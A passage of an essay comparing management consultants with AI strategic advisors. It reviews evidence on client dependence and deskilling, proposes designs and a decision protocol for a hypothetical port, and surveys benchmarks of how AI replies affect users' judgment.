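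Tamzen Isacsson, chief executive of the Management Consultancies Association, objected that the researchers relied on crude national statistics, interviewed no clients and did not focus on the quality of care. She also suggested that struggling trusts are more likely to seek help, so inefficiency may lead to consulting rather than the reverse. Consultingpoint's *Management consultants in the NHS* adds that regulators often direct the worst trusts to hire consultants. LSE's *Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS* reports the association's own figure of £6 back for every £1 in fees.

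The researchers replied in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, that their statistical methods let them "confidently exclude" the idea that inefficient trusts hire more consultants. Elsewhere, Sturdy and Kirkpatrick are more cautious and accept that such data cannot definitively prove causation. They also report finding no sign that consultants improved quality. Because nothing random determined which trusts hired consultants, the efficiency loss remains uncertain, but the £6 return looks very unlikely for these hospitals.

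### Did the consultants replace the managers?

In *Beyond hollowing out*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2023) studied 125 trusts over six years, during which average spending on consultants nearly trebled. Trusts with more managers per employee spent more on consultants. We might expect the opposite if trusts were handing over their thinking to consultants and so needed fewer managers, which critics call "hollowing out". The researchers suggest that managers use consultants to gain expertise, status and support for their plans.

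This finding is weaker than it sounds because the link between the proportion of managers and consultant spending is positive only after statistical adjustment, and it was not statistically significant in the main analysis. In the raw data, trusts with proportionally more managers spent *less* on consultants, probably because large hospitals spend more and have fewer managers per employee.

The adjustment is also questionable. To separate cause from effect, the researchers needed factors that affect how many managers a trust has but are otherwise unrelated to its consulting spending. One of the three they chose was the trust's past consulting spending, which doesn't meet that requirement because the group had already found that past spending leads directly to more spending.

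They also found no sign that consulting led to fewer managers later, but the estimate is too imprecise for us to learn much from it. Within its margin of error, a doubling of consulting spending could be associated with anything from the loss of every manager to an increase of more than half. The number of managers also doesn't measure what they can do. A trust could keep all its managers even if they stopped planning services themselves and supervised contracts instead.

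The most useful result for an AI client may be that trusts bought less outside advice where a larger share of their managers did work like that of consultants, such as planning, analysis and managing change. An increase of one percentage point in the share of these internal consultants went with about 4% less spending. They might recognize a poor proposal or do the work themselves, though they might also be protecting their jobs from competitors.

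### Clients who stopped

Belgian companies behaved very differently. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) used tax records of nearly every sale between Belgian businesses from 2002 to 2023. Consultancies keep their client lists secret, but these records show who paid the ten largest strategy and management consultancies, and how much.

The researchers looked for each firm's first big purchase, defined as a year in which it spent at least €50,000 on these consultancies and at least three times its average over the previous three years. They compared 296 firms that made such a purchase with firms that never hired any of the ten consultancies, weighting the comparison firms so that the two groups had followed parallel paths in the four years before the purchase.

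| | Clients compared with similar firms, average over five years |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | 3.6% higher |
| Average wage | 2.7% higher |
| Employment | About 2.5% lower, but could be chance |
| Revenue | About 1% higher, but could be chance |
| Profit margin | No clear change |

The productivity and wage gains built up gradually. But the margin of error is wide, and the gain in value added per worker could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 7%. Dismissals rose slightly, but workers' share of the value added did not fall, which counts against the suspicion that consultants mainly help owners take money from staff. Firms that had been less productive gained more.

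These firms chose to hire consultants, so something else may have caused some of the gain. A chief executive who has already decided to reorganize a company may hire consultants to help push the plan through, and the company might have become more productive without them. In a survey for the study, 64% of academic experts and 52% of consultants agreed that this kind of backing is usually consultants' main contribution.

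The payments are better evidence about dependence. The average client spent about €600,000 on consultants in the first year, €300,000 in the second and under €200,000 after that. Fewer than 40% of clients were still buying one year after the big purchase, and about 20% were after two years. Productivity kept rising after most of the consultants had left, which suggests the firms could function without them.

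But the method leaves out some of the clients most likely to be dependent. A firm that buys heavily every year never has a sudden jump in spending, so it doesn't enter the comparison. Bijnens and colleagues say such firms are few, extremely large and often semi-public, which makes them rather like hospital trusts. The records also cover only the ten chosen consultancies, so a client that switched to Deloitte or a small local firm would look as if it had stopped using consultants. English hospitals, by contrast, report all their consulting spending in one figure, which was zero in fewer than 5% of the yearly accounts.

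### What stayed after the consultants left

Two experiments randomly decided which firms got consultants, so they provide stronger evidence about cause. In one, researchers offered free consulting in 2008 to textile companies near Mumbai with about 270 employees each. IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* describes how an international consultancy spent a month assessing the factories of all 17 companies, then worked with 11 of them for four more months, spending about 15 days a month at each factory. The consultants introduced up to 38 ordinary practices, such as recording defects by type and keeping the floor tidy. Defects fell by about half and productivity rose by 16.6% within a year.

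*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports on the factories nine years after the experiment. Those that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than factories that had received no help. According to David McKenzie's *The Toyota way or Entropy?* (World Bank), factories tended to keep practices that had quickly improved quality or reduced stocks, such as defect records and preventive maintenance. They tended to drop wall charts, written procedures and meetings that needed a manager's attention every day.

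Factories most often dropped a practice because a new plant manager had arrived. The next most common reason was that directors lacked time. Fewer factories dropped a practice because they thought it was harmful. So some of the knowledge depended on particular people and was lost when they left. Companies also copied practices from the factories where the consultants had worked to their other factories.

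The second experiment was closer to strategy. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) studied 432 small businesses in the Mexican state of Puebla, 150 of which won subsidized consulting in a lottery. Eighty accepted, according to J-PAL's *Boosting Firms' Productivity in Mexico with Consulting Services*. A local consultant met each owner for four hours a week for a year. The program was meant to last two years, but government funding ran out.

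After the first year, productivity had risen by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while the evidence on profits was mixed. Over the five years after the program, the businesses that won the lottery employed 57% more people than the rest. That figure is imprecise, and one new hire is a large percentage increase for a business with a handful of workers. Owners had mostly improved their marketing and accounts. In interviews, two of the consultancies said owners had been absorbed in daily operations and lacked clear goals, so the consultants had helped them write a growth plan.

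Consulting doesn't always work so well. Bruhn and colleagues cite another experiment in which one-to-one advice hurt very small firms at first and made no difference in the long run. The successes involved practices that a client can see working, such as recording defects or keeping accounts. Knowing how to judge a forty-year terminal is harder to pass on, as Shell's internal consultants found.

### Buying again, losing skill and getting bad advice

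People who call an organization "addicted" to consultants may mean that it keeps hiring them, that it can no longer do the work itself, or that their advice is poor. The evidence is different for each claim.

| Clients | Did they keep buying? | Did they lose ability? | Were the results poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospital trusts | Yes | Unknown | Probably somewhat, though disputed |
| Belgian companies | Mostly not | Not measured, but productivity kept rising | No |
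| Indian textile companies | More often than companies without help | No, they kept about half of what they had adopted | No |
| Mexican small businesses | Unknown | Unlikely, since they kept growing | No |

Repeat buying is weak evidence of dependence. The Indian companies that had received free help were more likely to hire consultants with their own money later, but they were also better run. They had probably learned what a consultant could do for them.

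A client can also keep buying advice that it could produce itself. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* reports on a 2026 study of the NHS's own teams that advise on strategy and reform. Managers sometimes pay outsiders for this work because they don't know the teams exist. The NHS wastes money this way, but it still has the skill to do the work itself.

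A client can also lose the ability to do the work itself, which is more dangerous and harder to detect. Suppose the port buys its traffic forecasts from an excellent firm for fifteen years. The forecasts are accurate and the fee is reasonable, but by the end nobody at the port can make a forecast, and the accounts don't show that loss. Only the Indian study came close to checking for this, because the researchers went back to see what the factories did without the original consultants. The studies of hospital trusts and Belgian companies didn't test whether managers could do the consultants' work alone. So there is decent evidence that some clients keep buying and that others learn, but almost none for the central claim of *The Big Con*, that clients forget how to do the work.

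### What changes when the advisor is an AI

The consultants' price protected their clients' skills to some extent. Advice is worth buying when

*v* × *g* > *f*,

where *v* is the amount at stake, *g* is the fraction of it that the advice adds on average, and *f* is the cost of getting the advice. If advice adds 2%, a consultancy that charges €600,000 is worth hiring only for decisions worth more than €30 million. An AI answer that costs €20, mostly in staff time, is worth getting for anything above €1,000. The port would hire consultants for the terminal and leave its planners to work out next quarter's traffic. With AI, it makes sense to ask about both, and the quarterly forecasts are where the planners get their practice.

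Cheap advice also reaches businesses that previously had none. In Mexico, most of the owners who turned down the consultants said they couldn't afford the fee, even though the state was paying at least 70% of it. A business like that is more likely to gain skills from advice than to lose them, because it has few to lose.

Consultants also leave, and the Belgian and Mexican firms improved after theirs had gone. The departure itself may have helped, since managers who know that help will end in a year have a reason to learn. An AI advisor is available every day, so its clients never have to find out what they can do alone. In this respect, the hospital trusts that bought advice year after year resemble AI clients more than the Belgian companies do. The trusts also had the worst results, but public hospitals differ from private companies in too many ways to attribute those results to the constant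 advice.

Consultants can also help put their advice into practice, which a chatbot usually leaves to the client. The Indian consultants spent half of every month in the factory and got the new practices running. This difference may explain why less productive firms gained more from consultants in Belgium, while the weaker business owners in Kenya did worse with an AI mentor, since a consultant can stop a client from picking the wrong suggestion. The firms were very different, however. AI agents that can carry out more of the work may narrow the gap between chatbots and consultants, but they would give the client even less to do.

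AI companies share some of the incentives of consultancies. *Rethinking the Governance of External Consultancy in the Public Sector* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi, 2025) lists sales-driven incentives and commercial secrecy among the problems with consultants. PolicyBristol wants consultancies to stop rewarding staff for repeat business and to encourage them to challenge clients. An AI company that charges a flat subscription gains nothing from an extra question and may lose money on it, but it wants the client to renew. One that charges by use profits from every question. In both cases, a client that has learned to manage without the product is worth less to the seller, and a free trial can work much like McKinsey's free note-taking in Rome.

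A consultancy can tell its partners to put the client's abilities first, but each partner still has a sales target. An AI developer, by contrast, can train every copy of a model not to encourage unhealthy reliance, as Anthropic says it tries to do. But if the training instead rewards whatever keeps users coming back, that will also affect every copy.

An AI advisor's memory could help or harm the client. When consultants finish, much of what they learned about the company leaves with them. An AI advisor with access to the port's files could keep a record of every major decision and the reasons for it. That might have helped the Indian factories, where new managers often abandoned practices that an AI could have explained. But if the only good record of the port's reasoning is in a vendor's system, the port will find that system much harder to leave than a consultancy, and the vendor can raise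 its price.

Finally, an AI advisor serves everyone, including competitors. Large consultancies also work for competitors, and Mazzucato complains that much of their advice is "cut-and-paste". But Bijnens and colleagues found that consultants do sometimes turn clients away, though rarely, and that conflicts of interest are among the main reasons. An AI company will not turn away a port because a rival port is already a customer. It can keep the two ports' data separate and still give both the same way of thinking about strategy.

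For ordinary good practice, this is mostly an advantage. Nine years after the Indian experiment, few of the practices had spread between companies, so many factories still lacked methods that worked nearby. AI could pass on such methods in a day. But if the port wants a plan that its rival lacks, it will probably need to bring something of its own, such as its staff's knowledge of the harbour and its customers.

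## How an advisor can be designed to keep the client thinking

Telling planners to be more skeptical can make them reject good advice along with bad. Designers can instead change when the client sees the AI's view, what the AI shows, how readily it gives a full answer, and what it tells people about how they use it. The client can also change its working routines. Researchers have tested several of these options, mostly on online volunteers who worked for less than an hour.

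### Committing to a view first

People who form their own view before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. Requiring them to form a view first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for steps that interrupt a quick judgment, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

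| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did far better on those meals. The three designs worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer is better than just waiting.

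Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the meals where the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, forcing improves decisions only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and a current model should err less often than that on most questions with clear answers. The case for forcing is therefore stronger where nobody knows the AI's error rate, as with the terminal, or where the client wants the practice.

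People also found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A vendor that adjusts its product to please users could easily remove the features that protect them.

Experts who form a judgment before seeing an AI's advice may be reluctant to change it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice made less use of that advice, even though the AI was more accurate. A client can reduce this risk by asking people for a probability and the evidence that would change it, which are easier to revise than a verdict.

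### Early or late help

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a task much closer to a board's. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had polluted the city's water offered to deal with the pollution if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay defending their decision on the offer.

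They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgments about how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for errors and repetition.

| Average essay score | AI in first third | AI throughout | AI in last third | No AI |
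|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the AI from the start, but people given 30 minutes did better if they started alone. This reversal is very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.001). However, no single difference between two groups was statistically significant at 30 minutes, so the benefit of starting alone is less certain than the benefit of early help when time is short.

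In the 30-minute groups, people with early access to the AI and people with late access both had 20 minutes to work without it. Those who had used the AI first still wrote weaker essays on average. Compared with people who had only 10 minutes, they added almost no arguments that the AI hadn't given them. Zhi and colleagues suspect that the AI's first replies settled what participants thought the decision was about. Most had not asked it to decide for them, and many had wanted only a summary or a fact check.

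Late help didn't raise scores above those of people with no AI, but it made the essays more balanced. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer averaged 3.4 with late help and 4.4 without AI. Eight people who had written only arguments against the offer used the last ten minutes to add some in its favor. That may be the most useful effect for a board, since people who have worked alone for weeks can become attached to one side. But the scores don't measure whether anyone made the right decision.

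The order may matter for groups too. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment with 414 people, compared groups in which an AI helped each member separately with groups in which it helped everyone together. Groups with separate help were better at turning limited knowledge into the correct decision, although participants rated the whole-group version higher for quality. This is some reason to have directors write down their views before they meet.

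### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives you an answer. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

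Miller proposes building AI like Prudence and calls the approach evaluative AI. The system may narrow a long list to a few plausible options, but the person chooses which to examine, and the system gives evidence for and against each. An ordinary explanation, by contrast, supports only the option the AI has picked. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthetists in which those who fixed on one idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

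One way to measure such evidence is the weight of evidence, which Le and colleagues used. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*, it is

log[*P*(*x* | *h*)/*P*(*x* | not *h*)].

The fraction divides how common the fact is when the hypothesis is true by how common it is when the hypothesis is false. Suppose 40% of port expansions that paid off had no long contract with their main customer, compared with 80% of those that failed. The fraction is then 0.4/0.8, or one half. Its logarithm is negative, so the lack of a contract counts against building.

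The fraction also shows how far to change a forecast. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance is the same as odds of 1.5. Multiplying those odds by the fraction, one half, gives 0.75, or a chance of about 43%. A planner who sees this calculation can dispute the 40% or the 80%, which is harder to do with a bare recommendation.

Le and colleagues had 302 people judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, while others saw no prediction, only the evidence for and against each price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

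People who saw a prediction agreed with the AI on 74% of the houses it got wrong, compared with 53% for those who saw only evidence. But people who saw only evidence also disagreed with the AI more often when it was right (24% of the time, compared with 18%). They took no longer, and their probability forecasts were slightly more accurate. The advantage of showing only evidence would shrink if the AI made fewer mistakes and, by the same calculation as for the meals, would disappear once the AI was wrong less than about a quarter of the time.

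Evidence can mislead people, just as a recommendation can. One house in a follow-up study had sold for a high price, but everything the AI showed pointed to a medium price. Every participant who had evidence on all three prices chose the medium one.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a particular theme linked some of the words in a puzzle, and examined how much evidence they required before saying yes. The AI's help, prepared with GPT-4, was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ detectably, but people who got recommendations said yes on weaker evidence than people without AI. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much evidence as people without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got a plain recommendation.

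A lower standard isn't always worse. People without AI were very reluctant to say yes in this task, so the recommendations may have corrected some of their caution. But a port that approves expansions on weaker evidence will build more bad terminals along with more good ones, and the directors might not notice that their standard had changed. People with more relevant knowledge judged the puzzles better, but their standard fell no less.

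Miller thinks evaluative AI suits important, infrequent decisions for which people have time, and accepts that a plain recommendation may be better for decisions made in bulk. He also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. A simple compromise for a strategic advisor is to show the evidence first and the recommendation later, though neither experiment tested that order.

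### Panels of disagreeing personas

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot's single, complete-looking answer hides the alternatives it leaves out. An obvious remedy is to have several AI advisors disagree in front of the client.

Engelland (2026) argues for this approach in *AI as executive advisor*, written for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI to lawyers. A colleague built two personas, one modeled on a chief technology officer and the other on a chief financial officer. When the manufacturer Eaton announced a $9.5 billion acquisition of a cooling company, the first persona's analysis covered why AI's growing need for cooling made the deal attractive, and the second's covered whether the price made sense. An executive who read both would probably ask better questions than one who read either alone, but this is an anecdote rather than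 a test.

Engelland uses the case of Krafton, a South Korean game company, to warn about single advisors. Its chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid a $250 million payment to one of the company's studios, followed the resulting plan and lost in a Delaware court. But a senior colleague had already said that the idea wouldn't work and would invite a lawsuit, and the chief executive looked for a way around that objection. A panel of personas can't help a client who keeps only the opinion they like.

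Personas built on the same model may also share its blind spots. They can disagree about whether to build the terminal while all assuming that the port's future lies in containers, much as the models in the study of fashionable advice tended to favor the same options.

The closest research is on AI that plays devil's advocate. People find that role awkward and often argue poorly for things they don't believe, so an AI might do it better. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), one such AI improved groups' risk predictions under some conditions, but research on these AIs has mostly used tasks whose answers researchers can check.

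An AI dissenter might also help junior staff. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant felt less alone in disagreeing because the AI disagreed too, while another thought the extra effort was pointless if the outcome stayed the same. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared an AI that made its own counterarguments with one that passed on junior members' objections anonymously. The AI that made its own counterarguments supported juniors better, and juniors were less satisfied with the one that passed on their objections. For the port, this suggests using the AI to raise new objections and letting the planners voice their own.

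### Questions and hints

An advisor can also hold back the answer and offer questions or hints, as ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode do for students. In the Turkish school experiment, hints prevented the loss of learning but produced no gain. Aristotle, which coached managers through their reasoning, didn't improve their plans on average.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research on two further problems. Withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, and users may get around the restriction when an unrestricted AI is available. If the port's planners used an unrestricted AI, the port's own tool would not record who had looked at an answer early, and the directors might believe the planners had worked alone when they hadn't.

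A gentler design gives hints by default and the full answer to anyone who asks for it. Maier and colleagues used this design in their experiment on fractions. Fewer than 40% of the people who had the AI without any further intervention ever asked for a complete answer, and their scores afterward weren't detectably worse than those of people who had practiced without AI. Asking takes only a few words, but the client has to decide to do it. The design also mostly avoids the charge of paternalism, and it fits the AI developers' rules, which leave the choice largely to the client.

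### Telling people what they handed over

Maier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether feedback could change how people use an AI that will answer anything. In August 2026 they gave 704 people in Britain ten fraction practice problems, then a six-problem test without AI. One group practiced without AI, and the others had access to it.

After each problem, some people read a short note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something they might notice about their own understanding. The note didn't include advice to use the AI less. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. A third group got both the note and the points, and a fourth used the AI with neither.

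| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, which are the odds of something happening with the feedback divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio for asking for a full answer was 0.47, so someone who would otherwise ask on 20% of problems would ask on a little over 10%. The ratio for solving a test problem was 1.51, which would raise a 60% chance to about 69%.

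The group averages moved less, by about five percentage points for each outcome. The odds ratios describe the change for an individual, and many people had little room to change. About 60% of those with AI never asked for a full answer.

The evidence is also weaker than the two ratios suggest. The plausible range is 0.22 to 1.00 for the first and 0.98 to 2.33 for the second, so both just reach 1, which would mean no effect. The results count as statistically significant because the researchers had committed in advance to one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement. Both would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in an ordinary two-sided test. People with feedback also did about as well on the test as those who had practiced without AI, so the notes at best prevented a loss.

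The points scheme had no detectable effect on requests for full answers or on test scores. It made people use the AI less, but they seem to have given up useful hints along with answers. The points were worth nothing, so real money might have worked differently. Still, the result is a reason for companies to be wary of ranking staff by how little they use AI.

Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. People who had just asked for a full answer asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. A strategic advisor could give similar feedback in a short quarterly note: "You have asked me for the traffic forecast five times this year. Each time I chose which customers to treat as uncertain." The note would take little effort to produce, and the client would still get every answer. Nobody knows whether managers would still read the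 notes after a year, because Maier and colleagues tested people immediately after a single session.

### Routines around the advisor

Some of the client's thinking depends on habits that software can't supply. The simplest is to record forecasts and score them later. Before each quarter, the port's planners could write down their own forecast, then the AI's, then the one they decide to use. If they gave a customer a 60% chance of renewing, the AI gave 80% and they settled on 70%, the Brier penalties after a renewal would be 0.16, 0.04 and 0.09. One result means little, but after a few dozen the planners would start to see whether their changes to the AI's forecasts help. They would also get fast feedback, which they can't get from the terminal.

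If one planner always works with the AI, that person's departure could leave nobody who knows how the forecasts work. In the Indian factories, good practices often disappeared when a new plant manager arrived. To reduce this risk, the port could rotate staff through the analysis, having each planner build one quarterly forecast a year by hand and pairing recruits with someone who has done it before. The drawback is that the forecasts would sometimes take longer and be less accurate than if the port's best analyst had made them.

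An occasional exercise without AI can show whether people still have a skill and give them practice at it. For the port, a morning might be enough. The planners would read a folder of shipping news and customer letters, then say which customer is most likely to leave and what the port should do about it. They would be practicing the kind of thinking that the airline pilots found hardest without their displays.

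Zhi and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and suggest that workplace tools could unlock only after people write down a first approach, but they didn't test either idea. The case for these routines comes mostly from how people learn other skills, so the port should begin with those that take little time or money.

### A protocol for the second terminal

For the terminal decision, the port could combine these ideas in six steps. The hours are rough guesses for a team of five planners and a board of eight.

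1. **Write first views alone.** Each planner estimates the chance that traffic will exceed capacity within eight years, picks an option and lists the evidence that would change their mind. Each director writes a paragraph. Until they have finished, the advisor answers only factual questions, such as how many containers the rival port handled last year. This takes about 48 hours of staff time.
2. **Examine every option.** The advisor sets out the evidence for and against building at once, building in phases, extending the present terminal and waiting. It includes the record of similar projects elsewhere. The planners check the sources and add what only they know, such as the letter in which the big shipping line hints that it may leave. This takes about 60 hours.
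3. **Attack the favorite.** Two people make the strongest case against the leading option. They use a fresh AI conversation that contains the evidence but not the team's conclusion. They also ask what the port could do if it gave up on containers. This takes about 20 hours.
4. **Get the recommendation.** The planners revise their forecast, and the advisor then gives its own view in plain terms. It might recommend building the first phase now and committing to the second only if the big shipping line signs a ten-year contract. It states its probability, the main risk and what would change its mind.
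5. **Explain the differences and decide.** The planners tell the board where they and the advisor disagree and why. The board chooses, and writes down its reasons. Together with the previous step, this takes about 36 hours.
6. **Keep the record.** The port files the first views, the advice and the decision, along with a few forecasts that it can check within two years, such as whether the shipping line renews. Filing and later reviews take about 16 hours.

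The total is 180 hours, spread over perhaps three weeks. At $110 an hour, that costs about $20,000, the figure in the earlier break-even example. That is a tiny part of the terminal's cost, but it would be far too much for a $200,000 purchase.

The client always gets the recommendation, but late. Anyone who wants it sooner can open it, and the tool records that they did. This is better than locking the recommendation, which would only send people to another chatbot, and the record shows the directors which views the planners formed without seeing it. The planners' first views should go to the board without names, so that nobody has to defend a forecast just because they wrote it.

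Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. The experiments on forcing, timing and evidence give some support to the first, second and fourth steps, while the third depends on the much thinner research on devil's advocates. Planners could also start following the steps without thinking. A planner who knows the AI's answer is coming might write down any number to get past the first step, which is one reason to score the forecasts later.

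### When to skip the protocol

If a storm damages the quay and a dozen ships are waiting outside the harbour, the port's managers should ask the AI immediately. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people with only 10 minutes did worst when they had to start without the AI, and 38% of them made little or no use of it once it became available. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people who saw advice before answering were faster than those who saw it afterward and about as accurate overall, although they followed more wrong advice. In an emergency, the time saved is usually worth that risk. Once the ships are in, the managers can spend an hour working out what they would have done without the AI and whether it would have been better.

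The port should also skip the protocol for decisions that it can easily reverse, and for routine ones where the AI has a good record and nobody has private information. For decisions in between, such as a new fee at one berth, a short version may be enough. The responsible manager spends ten minutes writing down a forecast and a reason, then reads the recommendation.

Managers will be tempted to call too many things emergencies. A chief executive who starts preparing the night before a board meeting has as little time as one facing a storm, but could have started three weeks earlier. The chair should approve each exception for a major decision and record the reason. If most of the exceptions result from late starts, the board needs to put these decisions on its calendar sooner.

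## How to test whether an advisor preserves foresight

A company that sells a strategic advisor can easily show that clients like it and write better plans with it. But the port needs to know whether its planners will still notice a change in the market when they work without the advisor. To find out, somebody has to test the planners as well as the advisor, and test the planners again months later.

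### What ratings and better plans leave out

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined how people rate chatbot conversations that may weaken their judgment. It used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. The classification covered conversations that could give people false beliefs, and those in which people handed Claude their moral judgments or important personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

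The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly come to believe something false. They were well below average where users had acted against their own values, often because those users said they regretted it. Users can't mark an advisor down for a mistake they haven't noticed. A board that accepts a bad traffic forecast could rate the advisor highly for years before noticing the error.

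This evidence comes mostly from private life. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. So the study gives reason to distrust ratings, but doesn't show how often AI misleads executives.

Good results achieved with an AI can also mislead us about a person's own skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored by how many of 64 discs they held at the end. Players with an AI's help averaged 27.3 discs, and those without it averaged 21.5. In rounds without AI, those who had used it held only 0.25 discs more than the others, with a plausible range from 0.6 fewer to 1.1 more, so at most about a fifth of the advantage remained.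 Players hadn't become worse, but a vendor that measured only the assisted round would have reported a large improvement.

### Testing the advisor's replies

Researchers can test an advisor's behavior without any clients. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six behaviors they think help people stay in charge of their own lives, and tested 25 models on them in *HumanAgencyBench*.

| Behavior | What earns a high score | Average score |
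|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out the one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who asks the AI to make it | 39.2% |
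| Encourage learning | Guiding a student who has asked not to be told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial advisor | 33.0% |

For each behavior, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 test messages and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar messages and used the most typical one from each group. OpenAI's o3 then graded the replies, starting from 10 points and deducting for faults. When the behavior is encouraging learning, a reply loses 7 points for giving the final answer, 5 for giving a method that leaves the user nothing to work out, and 4 for asking no guiding questions. One reply from Claude 3 Haiku had all three faults and another worth 2 points, so it scored zero.

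Scores differed widely between developers. On deferring decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. But Anthropic's models scored worst on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Claude 4.1 Opus led on encouraging learning with 62.0%, compared with 42.9% for GPT-5. Newer models asked many more clarifying questions, but they weren't reliably better on other measures. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 90% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7%.

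All these models are now old. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models more broadly, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. An AI played the user in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns each. On learning, the models showed the helpful behavior the researchers were looking for in 45.9% of conversations and avoided the harmful behavior in only 16.3%. On agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%. However, the simulated users were told to provoke a failure and to change tactics if the model resisted, so ordinary clients would probably see fewer failures.

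A client may also not want an advisor that scores highly. If the port's chief executive asks for a decision and the advisor replies "build in two phases", the advisor would lose points for not deferring, although under OpenAI's Model Spec it should answer. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as targets.

More importantly, both benchmarks score replies rather than their effects on people. A reply full of guiding questions earns a high mark even if the planner ignores it and asks another chatbot. Guidance can also fail to improve learning, as the hints in the Turkish school experiment did. Conversely, HumanAgencyBench would have given a lower score to the AI's first reply to the two programmers in Shen and Tamkin's best-scoring group, who had it write all their code before asking it questions. Tests of replies are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, so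 they are useful for choosing which advisors to study, but Sturgeon and colleagues themselves call for randomized trials with people.

### Four measures of the client

To learn what an advisor does to its clients, the port could measure its planners in four ways.

| Measure | Example | What a poor result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with the advisor | Forecast next quarter's traffic and name the main risks, using the AI | The advisor isn't helping |
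| Performance without it | Do the same for a comparable set of questions with the AI turned off | The planners can't do the work alone |
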